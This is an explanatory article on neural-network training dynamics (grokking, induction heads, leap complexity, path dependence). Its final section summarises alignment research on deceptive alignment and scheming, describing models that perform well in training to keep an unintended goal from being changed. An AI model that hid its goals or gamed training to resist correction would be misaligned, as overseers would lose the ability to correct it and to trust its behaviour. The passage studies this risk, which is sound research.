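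The theory led to the surprising prediction that further training on a small enough part of its data should make a grokked network go back to memorising. This "ungrokking" occurred in experiments on networks that started with perfect test accuracy. When they were trained on few enough of their original examples, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. As predicted, the fall came at about the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay, α, because α scales the penalty on both circuits equally. Similar experiments on nine other tasks mostly gave the same pattern.

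Near the critical size, the theory allows for a mixture of the two circuits, which would raise test accuracy late in training but not to 100%. Varma and colleagues looked for this "semi-grokking" with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed it at the end of training, and one levelled off at 83%. Others paused at a middling accuracy before generalising fully. Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory did not predict whether mixtures would occur and only a few runs ended with one.

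However, the critical size varies between runs. One run from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that started from a general solution kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept of a critical size oversimplified because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a run finds.

One of Nanda and colleagues' results also fits the theory poorly. With modulus 53, their networks never generalised at the usual weight decay but did when it was five times stronger. They suggest that memorising so few pairs needs only small weights, so it takes stronger weight decay to favour the general circuit. In Varma and colleagues' theory, stronger weight decay can speed up the change but cannot reverse which circuit needs smaller weights. Both groups could be right about what happened if the networks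 trained with the usual weight decay were moving towards the general solution and training ended too early, but neither group tested this.

### A sparse network inside a dense one

Grokking also appears on a task with a very different solution. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on strings of 40 inputs, each 1 or −1. The correct output was the product of three particular inputs, and the network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three they were.

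To find the part of the network that determined its answers, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until removing any more would have changed a prediction. Before grokking, a large share of the neurons was necessary. When test accuracy jumped, the number needed fell by orders of magnitude, ending at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 across the five seeds. The weights of these neurons were about average in size until shortly before the jump, then grew rapidly while most of the others shrank towards zero.

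This agrees with Varma and colleagues' account, in which weight decay moves the network from one circuit to another. But the sparse circuit showed less sign of a long hidden build-up than the Clock did. That may be because the size of a neuron's weights is a much cruder measure than the restricted loss, which tracks a known algorithm.

Merrill and colleagues also question whether the early circuit only memorises. In transformers they trained on modular addition, test accuracy was above chance before grokking. It matched the share of test pairs whose reversed version was in the training data, as if the networks had learned that a + b equals b + a. On modular division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

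The final networks were small but not the smallest possible. A reviewer had pointed out that four neurons are enough. If X is the sum of the three relevant inputs, one such network computes

1.5·ReLU(X − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(1 − X) − 0.5·ReLU(X + 1) − 1.5·ReLU(−X − 1)

which is 1 when X is 3 or −1 and −1 when X is 1 or −3. None of the five runs found a solution with four neurons. As in the two-weight model from the first section, weight decay does not necessarily favour the smaller solution. Eight neurons can do the same job if each one detects one pattern of the three inputs, using weights of 1 or −1, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 0.5 or −0.5. Each neuron's input weights can shrink if its output weight grows to compensate. With the best balance, the squared weights add up to 16 in both networks. The penalty is then the same for both, although one uses twice as many neurons.

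### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, such as dropout. In a typical run without regularisation, the excluded loss never rose, so the general circuit apparently did not form. But other set-ups do grok without weight decay, so it cannot fully explain grokking.

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) describes a sudden change that a falling weight penalty cannot have driven, because the network was trained without regularisation. The network had one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, and Gromov trained it by plain gradient descent on about half of all pairs, with squared error as the loss. It first overfitted the training pairs, and test accuracy rose abruptly much later. The weights began to grow when grokking started, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' run they were shrinking.

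Vimal Thilak and colleagues had linked grokking without regularisation to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the training loss that occur with Adam. That explanation doesn't fit this run either, because Gromov did not use Adam and his training loss fell fairly steadily. The slow decline may matter because, with squared error, a network that classifies every training pair correctly can still be far from the target outputs, so the data can still push the weights towards a better circuit.

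Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself mildly favours efficient circuits, in addition to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking is usually slower and harder to produce without weight decay. The suggestion is speculative, but Gromov's comparisons fit it to some extent, since regularisation made grokking happen sooner and with less data. The size of the starting weights also matters. Ziming Liu and colleagues caused grokking on ordinary, non-mathematical data by making the starting weights very large.

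Gromov also worked out a formula for weights that solve modular addition, using waves with random phases (offsets). Gradient descent found nearly the same solution, but with phases that made the unwanted waves cancel more completely. The trained network was therefore more accurate than the formula at the same width, which means it used its neurons more efficiently.

### Jumps without a memorised circuit

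A loss curve can also fall in sudden steps when there is no earlier solution to remove. This happens when a useful mechanism has several parts that must grow together. Take two weights u and v and the loss

L = ½(1 − uv)²

with both weights starting at 0.001 and a step size of 0.01. Each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight, so at first both grow by only 1% per step. After about 460 steps they have reached 0.1, a hundred times their starting value, but the loss has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.49. In the next 340 steps it falls to about 0.005. Starting ten times lower would add about 230 steps to the plateau and leave the drop itself unchanged. A network with many such mechanisms, each starting at a different strength, would improve in a series of steps.

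Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found stepwise curves of this kind in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress many features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When most features are absent at any one time, the layer can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Each feature then gets a fraction of a dimension. Two features pointing in opposite directions along a line get half a dimension each, while five arranged as a pentagon in a plane get two fifths each.

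During training, features jumped between a few such fractions, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the smooth loss curves of larger models might consist of many small jumps like these. They used tiny networks and artificial data, so this was only a hypothesis about language models.

The best-studied jump in language models is the formation of induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If the text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. These heads form abruptly early in training, at about the same time as the model gets better at in-context learning, which means using information or examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are mainly responsible for this ability, but Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt later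 found that learning from examples depends mostly on a different set of heads.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing of this jump is highly predictable. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million weights and measured how strongly each attention head attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the text. If B is the batch size (the number of sequences per training step) and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, the heads begin to form after about

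e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) steps.

| Sequences per step | Tokens per sequence | Predicted steps | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

With larger batches, the jump happens after fewer training steps but more tokens. Model size made no significant difference, and the formula also fitted Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights. The correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.986, although this partly reflects how widely the settings varied.

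Aoyama and colleagues trained six of these settings with three seeds each and found little variation in when the heads formed. Three seeds are too few to rule out an occasional late run, but the result agrees with Trott's finding that previous-token heads appear at nearly the same time in all nine Pythia seeds. The timing of grokking varied much more across Nanda and colleagues' five runs. This may be because language models see new text at every step, and copying repeated phrases helps them predict it from the start, whereas a network that groks has already fitted its training data and is under only weak pressure to change further.

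The jump doesn't always happen, though its timing is predictable when it does. Induction heads never formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. In semi-artificial text where 10% of tokens repeated an earlier one in the relevant way, heads formed when the repeated token was followed by the same token as before at least 30% of the time, but not when this happened 10% or 20% of the time.

### When the new circuit is not better

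In these examples, the sudden change usually improved the network, but training can also replace a useful circuit with a less useful one. In ungrokking, an extreme case, the network moves to a solution with a lower total loss on its reduced training set and loses nearly all its accuracy on the rest of the data.

In-context learning can disappear in a similar way. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained transformers on artificial data where the network could get the answer either from examples in its context or from associations stored in its weights. In-context learning appeared first and then faded as the networks came to rely on their weights. The training loss kept falling during this change, but the networks got worse at handling new kinds of items, because their weights held no information about these items and only the context could supply the answer.

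Varma and colleagues suspect that efficiency explains this too. They note that in-context learning faded without weight decay but remained strong with it. If using the context works for any item, it should be more efficient than storing many separate associations. In-context learning would then correspond to the general circuit in grokking, although it appeared first rather than last.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that the network's final strategy was a hybrid. The network recalled the association from its weights, but this worked only if the correct label was also in the context. The hybrid competed with in-context learning and eventually replaced it. But the two strategies also shared parts of their circuits, and in this set-up in-context learning could not form quickly without the slow growth of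 the hybrid. They built a small mathematical model of this interaction and used it to find a set-up in which in-context learning emerged and persisted.

When one circuit replaces another during training, the two are therefore not always separate. If circuits share parts, suppressing one early in training might prevent another from forming. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, since the networks studied were small and trained on artificial tasks. But Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence from Yin and Steinhardt that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights.

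Old mechanisms can also survive when they no longer help. Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond to only one class, and researchers once hoped these neurons would explain how the networks work. According to Biderman and colleagues, later studies found that they harm performance and are left over from early training. Training had not removed them, although it did remove the old mechanism during the cleanup in Nanda and colleagues' run.

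Even a change that improves a network may not produce the best solution available. Varma and colleagues trained networks on small datasets, starting some from random weights and others from a general solution. The networks that started from the general solution always ended with a lower training loss on the same data, so the runs from random weights had missed better minima. The researchers mention that training to convergence is difficult at these dataset sizes, so much longer training might have closed some of the gap.

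An earlier jump does not always come with a lower final loss. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, increasing the batch size made induction heads form after fewer steps. It also lowered the final loss up to 64 sequences per step, but larger batches raised it again. Every run used the same billion tokens, so runs with larger batches took fewer steps, and the smaller number of steps is a more likely cause of the higher loss than the earlier jump.

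### What a plateau shows about the end of training

A flat loss curve is weak evidence that training has finished. Nanda and colleagues' network took about seven times as long to generalise as to memorise, and the training loss didn't show that the network was still changing. Near the critical dataset size, a plateau can last far longer. In one run by Varma and colleagues, with 1,532 training pairs, test accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the weight norm dropped and test accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent had found a more efficient general circuit.

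But a plateau doesn't show that a better solution will follow. Some runs stay on a plateau for as long as anyone has trained them. Gromov cites the function n³ + nm² + m in modular arithmetic, on which neither transformers nor simpler networks generalised even when trained on more than 90% of all cases. Nanda and colleagues' networks without regularisation looked much like networks about to grok when judged only by training and test accuracy.

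The weights can help distinguish these cases. In the main grokking run, the sum of squared weights fell throughout the plateau, which researchers could measure without understanding the circuit. Such a fall shows that the network is still changing, but not that its test accuracy will improve, since the weights may also shrink as a network ungroks. A rise doesn't rule out improvement either, because the weights grew during grokking in Gromov's experiments. Measures based on a known circuit are more informative, but researchers can use them only if they already know which circuit to look for.

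Avoiding the plateau can take less compute than waiting for it to end. When Nanda and colleagues trained on at least 60% of the pairs instead of 30%, their networks generalised at once. This fits the efficiency account, because memorising becomes less efficient as the amount of data grows. More data also provides more examples for learning the general circuit.

A large language model's total loss averages over many skills, so it can hide plateaus in individual ones. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues that found sudden gains on particular kinds of example while the overall loss curve stayed smooth. A steadily falling loss therefore does not show that every skill is improving, and a new skill may still be about to appear when the loss has nearly levelled off. A sudden improvement may not last, either. In the run that took 10 million epochs to generalise,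 the test loss began to rise again at around 32 million, and Varma and colleagues do not know why.

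## Whether the path of training decides where it ends

In grokking, a network leaves its first solution for a better one, but other networks keep their first solution for as long as anyone trains them. The argument that the path of training decides where it ends has three premises:

1. Each training step makes a small change based only on the slopes at the current weights.
2. A structure with several parts therefore forms only if the parts lower the loss before the structure is complete.
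3. Structures that form early can prevent others from forming later.

If all three are true, the final network depends on which solutions training could reach, and not only on which one is best.

The claim about small local changes is true of gradient descent almost by definition. A large step can jump over a ridge, as in the one-weight example in the first section. Developers can also restart from another seed or change the architecture, but each new run still searches locally.

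### Why the parts have to be useful along the way

The LessWrong user kh defends the claim about useful parts in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*. He thinks the chance of reaching a solution depends heavily on whether a series of small moves leads to it, each of which lowers the loss by itself. He describes two craters whose deepest points look the same from nearby. A valley runs down into one of them, so it collects water from a far larger area. Following the valley is like getting one weight right and then another, while reaching the isolated crater requires getting several right at once. kh expects the isolated crater's basin to be exponentially smaller as the number of weights grows, but he gives no proof. He also warns that describing networks in terms of separate structures may be a poor approach.

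For simple functions, there is an exact version of this idea. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied networks that receive d random inputs, only a few of which affect the correct output. If each input is 1 or −1, any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. They define its leap as follows:

leap = the smallest possible value, over all orderings of the products, of the largest number of new inputs that any product adds

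They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent, using a new example at each step, needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Function | New inputs added by each product | Leap | Steps | Steps if d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3, 3 | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
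| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |

The loss shows why the first two functions differ so much. Suppose it is half the average squared error and the network starts with an output of zero. For x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the loss starts at 1.5. Learning x₁ reduces it to 1, adding x₁x₂ to 0.5, and adding x₁x₂x₃ to zero. For x₁x₂x₃ alone, the loss starts at 0.5, and a network that uses only one or two of the three inputs cannot lower it, because whatever values those inputs take, the missing one makes the answer 1 half the time and −1 the other half.

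The network can still learn the product because a neuron starts with small weights on all its inputs. Its output includes a small term proportional to w₁w₂w₃, so the slope for w₁ is proportional to w₂w₃. With d inputs and starting weights of about 1/√d, that slope is about 1/d, or 0.01 for 100 inputs. Each random example also adds noise, which takes roughly 1/slope², or d², steps to average out. In the sum, part of the slope for w₁ does not depend on the other weights, so the network finds x₁ quickly.

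Abbe and colleagues proved a narrower result than they conjectured. The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose random starting weights favour no direction, with inputs that are either 1 or −1 or follow a bell curve, and it excludes some functions with special coefficients. The proof covers two-layer networks with smooth units and bell-curve inputs. It also uses a modified training procedure that trains one layer at a time and adds a step to keep the weights bounded. It applies to the product x₁x₂x₃ by itself, but not to the sum that adds one input at a time. The same three researchers had earlier proved that very wide two-layer networks learn a longer sum of that kind in about d steps.

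Their experiments with ordinary training fit the conjecture well. One target with 100 inputs was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs, which gives leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The loss fell in separate drops, with plateaus lasting roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. With 50 inputs, a two-layer network trained on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ found the three relevant inputs in under 5,000 steps without a plateau. With bell-curve inputs, a similar network also found the right inputs quickly but fit the products poorly, and a deeper network did better. The leap predicts how long it takes to find the relevant inputs better than it predicts total training time.

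These results support a weaker form of the premise about useful parts. A structure whose parts are useless alone can still form, but the time it takes rises steeply with the number of parts it needs. The networks of Merrill and colleagues in the previous section learned such a function, a product of three inputs out of 40. For ten inputs out of 40, the formula gives 40⁹ steps, or about 260 trillion. Large language models stop training before they converge, as kh points out, so a structure that takes too long doesn't form.

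In the rows for six inputs, adding x₁x₂x₃ to the target as a stepping stone makes the target longer but cuts the time from d⁵ to d². kh guesses that nearly everything real networks learn has such steps, each settling one very small thing. Leap complexity cannot test this guess for language, because nobody can write text prediction as a short sum of products.

### When an early structure blocks a later one

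The slope towards a new structure depends on the error that remains. Suppose the correct label is x₂x₃x₄, but x₁ equals the label in every training example. The network should learn to copy x₁ in about d steps, well before it could find the product. The error is then zero, so the slope towards the product is also zero. If x₁ is random in new examples, the network will be right only half the time.

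If x₁ matches the label in only 90% of the training examples, the network learns the product later, but still learns it. The best prediction from x₁ alone is 0.8x₁. The remaining error has a correlation of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 with the product, so the slope towards the product is about a third as strong as it was before the network learned x₁. Once the network has learned the product, x₁ adds nothing, and gradient descent reduces its contribution to zero. An early structure therefore permanently prevents the network from learning a later one only if it leaves almost no training error, or if training stops too soon.

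Early structures can also help later ones form. In the work by Singh and colleagues described in the previous section, in-context learning could not form quickly without the slow growth of a rival strategy. Knowing that a structure formed early is therefore not enough to predict whether it will help or hinder later ones.

### Objections from many dimensions and equivalent weights

One objection is that a network with billions of weights can move in so many directions that some path to the best solution nearly always exists. Safran and Shamir's experiments support this for barriers, because two spare neurons prevented every trap they had found. But extra width seems to help less with plateaus. Under the conjecture about leaps, the number of steps grows with the same exponent of d for all networks whose size is at most some fixed power of d, so widening a network within that range would not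 reduce d² steps to d.

Another objection is that later circuits can erase earlier ones, as in grokking. This can happen with weight decay, because the penalty still has a slope after the training error reaches zero, but the network may not move to the solution we want. In the example with x₁, copying one input probably requires smaller weights than multiplying three, so weight decay would favour the shortcut.

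Training may reach different weights that compute the same function. Reordering a layer's neurons, for example, changes the weights but not the network's output. Simon Pepin Lehalleur raises this objection in a reply that kh appended to his note. He reads kh as claiming that the path matters a great deal for the weights but very little for the function. Lehalleur is also more hopeful than kh that the geometry of the loss can explain which structures form. Such an explanation would make the path more predictable, but not irrelevant.

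Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made tiny changes to otherwise identical training runs. They compared the resulting networks both directly and after matching up their neurons as well as possible, to account for reordering. Changes made very early reliably drove the runs towards distinct minima, but the effect shrank rapidly as training went on. Networks at different minima can still give the same answers, so this is stronger evidence of differences in weights than in behaviour. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT are better evidence of differences in behaviour, since they performed alike on ordinary sentence pairs but very differently on the HANS pairs.

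### Three meanings of path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which the final network depends on details of how training went. Researchers use the term for at least three properties that can come apart:

- Variation across seeds is how much final networks differ when only the random choices change.
- Persistence is how far circuits from early training survive to the end.
- Sensitivity to intervention is how much the final network changes when someone deliberately alters part of the training.

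Training can end at nearly the same weights for every seed and still be sensitive to intervention. In the two-weight model from the first section, any two weights that add up to 2 are perfect. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, practically every seed ends close to (1, 1). But if we set the second input to zero for the first part of training, the first weight grows to about 2 while the second stays near zero. When we restore the second input, the loss is already almost zero, so the network stays near (2, 0). Without the intervention, a random start would have to be about 14 standard deviations from average to end there, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 10⁴⁵.

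A demonstration in an online discussion of path dependence showed the same pattern in a two-layer network 500 neurons wide, trained on toy data. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights changed the network's boundary between two classes. When the penalty was applied for only about the first 100 steps, its effect was still visible at least 5,000 steps later. Another participant agreed that such interventions can work but objected, mainly over terminology, to calling this path dependence, because ordinary random variation would almost never produce the same result.

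For *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on modular addition with a modulus of 9,973 and changed only the order of the examples. With two fixed orders, the networks reached 99.5% test accuracy after 487 and 659 passes, although they had seen only 0.3% of all possible pairs. The main wave frequency they learned matched the order of the data and was the same for every seed. If this holds up, the outcome depends strongly on the order of the examples, which most developers leave to chance, but hardly depends on the seed. The result comes from a single preprint by an independent researcher, so it needs replication.

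*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) tested whether differences caused by training order persist. Each pair of networks started from identical weights. One network trained on task A and then B, and the other on B and then A. Both then trained on the same examples from a third task, in the same order. Their behaviour became similar, but their internal representations stayed different for as long as the researchers measured them. The paper doesn't claim that the difference is permanent, and longer training might still remove it.

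A difference in training history can persist in the optimiser's running averages, the order in which examples arrive, or the weights. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes these three and notes that there is no agreed test for separating their effects. Adam's running averages fade within a few thousand steps at the default settings, so differences that last much longer are more likely to lie in the weights.

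### Language models that diverge and reconverge

In their comparison of Pythia seeds, Fehlauer and colleagues measured the difference between two models' probabilities for the next token with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = sum over tokens of p × ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero when two models give the same probabilities. If one model gives two tokens 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. The average divergence over many contexts went through four phases.

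| Training steps | Differences between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Small and steady | Almost nothing, since all tokens remain about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Fall sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rise sharply | How to use context |
| After 2,000 | Fall slowly in larger models | Further use of context, starting about when induction heads form |

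Models trained from different seeds are most similar when they have learned only how common each token is, which the data fully determine. They diverge when they begin to use context, since a model can learn many different things first. Larger models later converge again, which suggests that much of this divergence is temporary and comes from the order of learning. In the smallest models, most of the divergence remains.

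Reconvergence also varied across tokens. The models' predictions were more alike for function words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, even the predictions of the models with 410 million weights differed more at the end of training than at the start. They differed little at the start, however, because untrained models all give nearly equal probabilities to every token.

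The same divergence and slow reconvergence appeared when the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and in a set of BERT models trained from different seeds. The main measurements used only 4,662 tokens of mostly English text, and the learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected the timing of those phases. Models far larger than 410 million weights would probably agree even more closely on ordinary text. But two models can give similar probabilities with different circuits, and these measurements cannot detect such differences.

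### When training erases its starting point

Whether starting weights have a lasting effect depends strongly on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from random weights at 25 overall scales, the largest 25 times the smallest. They used ten seeds at each scale and measured the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

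| Training method | Gap with batches of 16 (points) | Gap with batches of 128 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent, step size 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| The same, step size 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| The same, step size 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Step size 0.01 with a strong penalty on squared weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

With the smallest step size and batches of 128, every scale gave more than 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6%. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. A standard, well-tuned recipe with large steps, momentum, weight decay and random alterations of the images removed the gap and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

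Das and colleagues explain this with a model that has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input x by both. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes. Suppose the correct output is x, so that any pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. Training that starts at (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1), but training that starts at (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49). A penalty on squared weights shrinks a² − b² at every step, so both runs eventually end near the same place. Without a penalty, plain gradient descent changes a² − b² in proportion to the square of the step size, while Adam changes it in proportion to the step size. At a step size of 0.001, Adam's change is about a thousand times larger, so training 17 times longer with plain gradient descent cannot make up the difference.

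The same reasoning applies to the intervention that led to (2, 0) in the earlier two-weight model. With weight decay as strong as in Nanda and colleagues' run, the difference between the weights halves about every 700 steps. After 7,000 steps, the two weights are almost equal again, so the intervention's effect has almost disappeared.

The experiment varied the scale of the starting weights, which changing the seed does not ordinarily do, so it measures sensitivity to an unusually large change. It also covers only one kind of network and one data set, and Das and colleagues present their formulas as a guide rather than a theorem for such networks. Still, the results are good evidence that path dependence depends on the whole training recipe. They agree with Jordan's observation that starting weights mattered more than data order in a study with an unusually low learning rate.

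### Ossification after pretraining

Pretraining can have a longer-lasting effect than a random start. In 2021, Danny Hernandez and colleagues found that small language models pretrained on text and then trained on a large amount of computer code could do worse than models trained on the code from scratch. They called this ossification because pretraining seemed to have made the weights less able to adapt.

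Later work found related problems in newer models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extra pretraining on general web text can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, though researchers would expect it to help. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that larger models keep their ability to learn for longer, but that the benefit grows more slowly than model size. It found signs of plasticity loss even when the mixture of training data never changed. Models that lost the ability to learn accumulated barely active neurons, attention heads that did little, and larger weights.

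Ossification is evidence that earlier training affects later learning, but not that it commits a network to one particular solution. A network with many inactive neurons may struggle to learn anything new, whatever it learned before. To show that an early circuit blocks a specific later one, researchers would need to find that the network can still learn other tasks of similar difficulty.

The problem is also partly avoidable. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes nine models with a billion weights each, pretrained with three strengths of weight decay and three learning rates. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay during pretraining led to better results after fine-tuning. The model that performed best after pretraining did not always perform best after fine-tuning, so choosing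 the best model at each stage can rule out the best final model.

### Arguments about the goals of AI systems

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, use similar arguments to predict what goals future models will have. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) considers a model that has an unintended goal but performs well in training so that training won't change that goal. During training it would behave just like a model with the intended goal, so gradient descent could not select between them by performance, and the outcome would depend on which kind of model it tends to find.

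Hubinger analyses two scenarios:

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Where similar runs end | At very different models | At essentially the same simple model |
| How to compare two kinds of model | By the number of changes needed to reach each, and how much each change improves performance | By how simple the finished models are |
| Evidence he cites | Varying results from copies of BERT and from reinforcement learning | Grokking, and similarities between trained networks and random ones that fit the data |

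He leaned slightly towards low path dependence in 2022, but thought both scenarios were plausible and accepted that the truth might lie between them. He also argued that deception of this kind is the default outcome of machine learning.

The evidence from grokking is weaker than he suggests. He describes such networks as always reaching the exact algorithm in the end, but Nanda and colleagues' five runs used different frequencies, and some of Varma and colleagues' runs on smaller data sets stopped at partial solutions. The comparison with random networks comes from Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches a given function about as often as that function appears among random weights that fit the training data. Their finding describes typical runs, so it doesn't show what a deliberate intervention could do. Das and colleagues also question how much the simplicity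 of random networks matters in practice, since the recipes that preserved the effect of the starting weights were the ones that could end with poor test accuracy.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* calls a model of this kind a schemer and considers two paths by which training might produce one. In the first, the model develops an ambitious long-term goal for unrelated reasons. Once it understands that it is in training, it performs well to protect that goal. In the second, the model understands its situation while its goal still earns less than the maximum reward. Gradient descent then changes the goal to whichever nearby one earns the most. So many long-term goals would give a model a reason to perform well that one of them may be the nearest.

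The premise about useful parts is a problem for the second story. Suppose a model wants gold coins within the current training episode, and dropping the time limit would make it a schemer. Gradient descent can make that change only if a slightly longer time limit already earns slightly more reward, and Carlsmith sees no clear reason to expect this. Scheming may also require new reasoning abilities that are useless until the goal has changed, in which case both would have to change in something like one large step. He considers this objection relatively strong but not decisive, because a space with so many dimensions may contain a gradual route that nobody has thought of.

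Carlsmith gives other reasons why a schemer might not be nearest. Training has already pushed the model towards goals that earn reward directly, so a small correction to one of those may be enough. If the model's motives are a messy collection of habits rather than one separate goal, redirecting them all towards the distant future would take more changes. But a large number of possible schemer goals gives gradient descent more chances to find one close by. He is substantially worried about both stories but has little confidence in either.

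If the path does not matter, the argument depends on which finished model is more efficient. A schemer could have a simpler goal, but it has to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning probably reduces efficiency more than a simpler goal improves it, though he isn't sure that either matters much.

Whether training favours the simpler or more efficient model depends on how simplicity and efficiency are measured. Weight decay favours small weights, which is different from favouring few weights, as the two-weight model showed. It may also differ from favouring goals that are short to describe in English. A standard transformer does the same amount of arithmetic per token whatever circuits it contains, so training penalises extra reasoning within a token only if that reasoning uses capacity that would have lowered the loss elsewhere, or if it requires larger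 weights. In a model that writes out its reasoning, a penalty on length would discourage extra reasoning more directly.

### What seed experiments can say about these arguments

Repeating a training run with different random seeds can test whether a measurable property is consistent under one recipe. If ten runs all share the property, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that exceptions are rarer than 1% takes about 300 runs without one. Nobody repeats the pretraining of the largest models that often, and the language models in the available suites of repeated runs are far smaller than the systems these arguments concern.

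Even if every seed produced the same structure, that would not show that training had found the simplest model, because the structure may just be the first one that every run reaches. Hubinger gives the example of an image classifier that could use either colour or shape to separate its training examples and always uses colour. This shows that gradient descent finds colour first, but not whether a network that already used shape would switch to colour.

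Variation between seeds rules out the claim that a training recipe always leads to the same model, but it does not show which early events caused the differences. It also provides little evidence about the models' goals unless researchers can measure them, because a schemer and a model with the intended goal would give the same answers on ordinary tests.

A better experiment is to start training from a known alternative and see whether the network leaves it. Varma and colleagues did this on small data sets. The networks that started from a general solution reached lower training loss than the others, which shows that the others ended where they did because of their training path and not because their solution was better. Researchers could run a similar test for goals by training small models to pursue different goals that earn equal reward, continuing to train all of them on the same data,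 and checking whether they converge on one goal. Strong weight decay and long training would give the models the best chance of converging on the more efficient goal.
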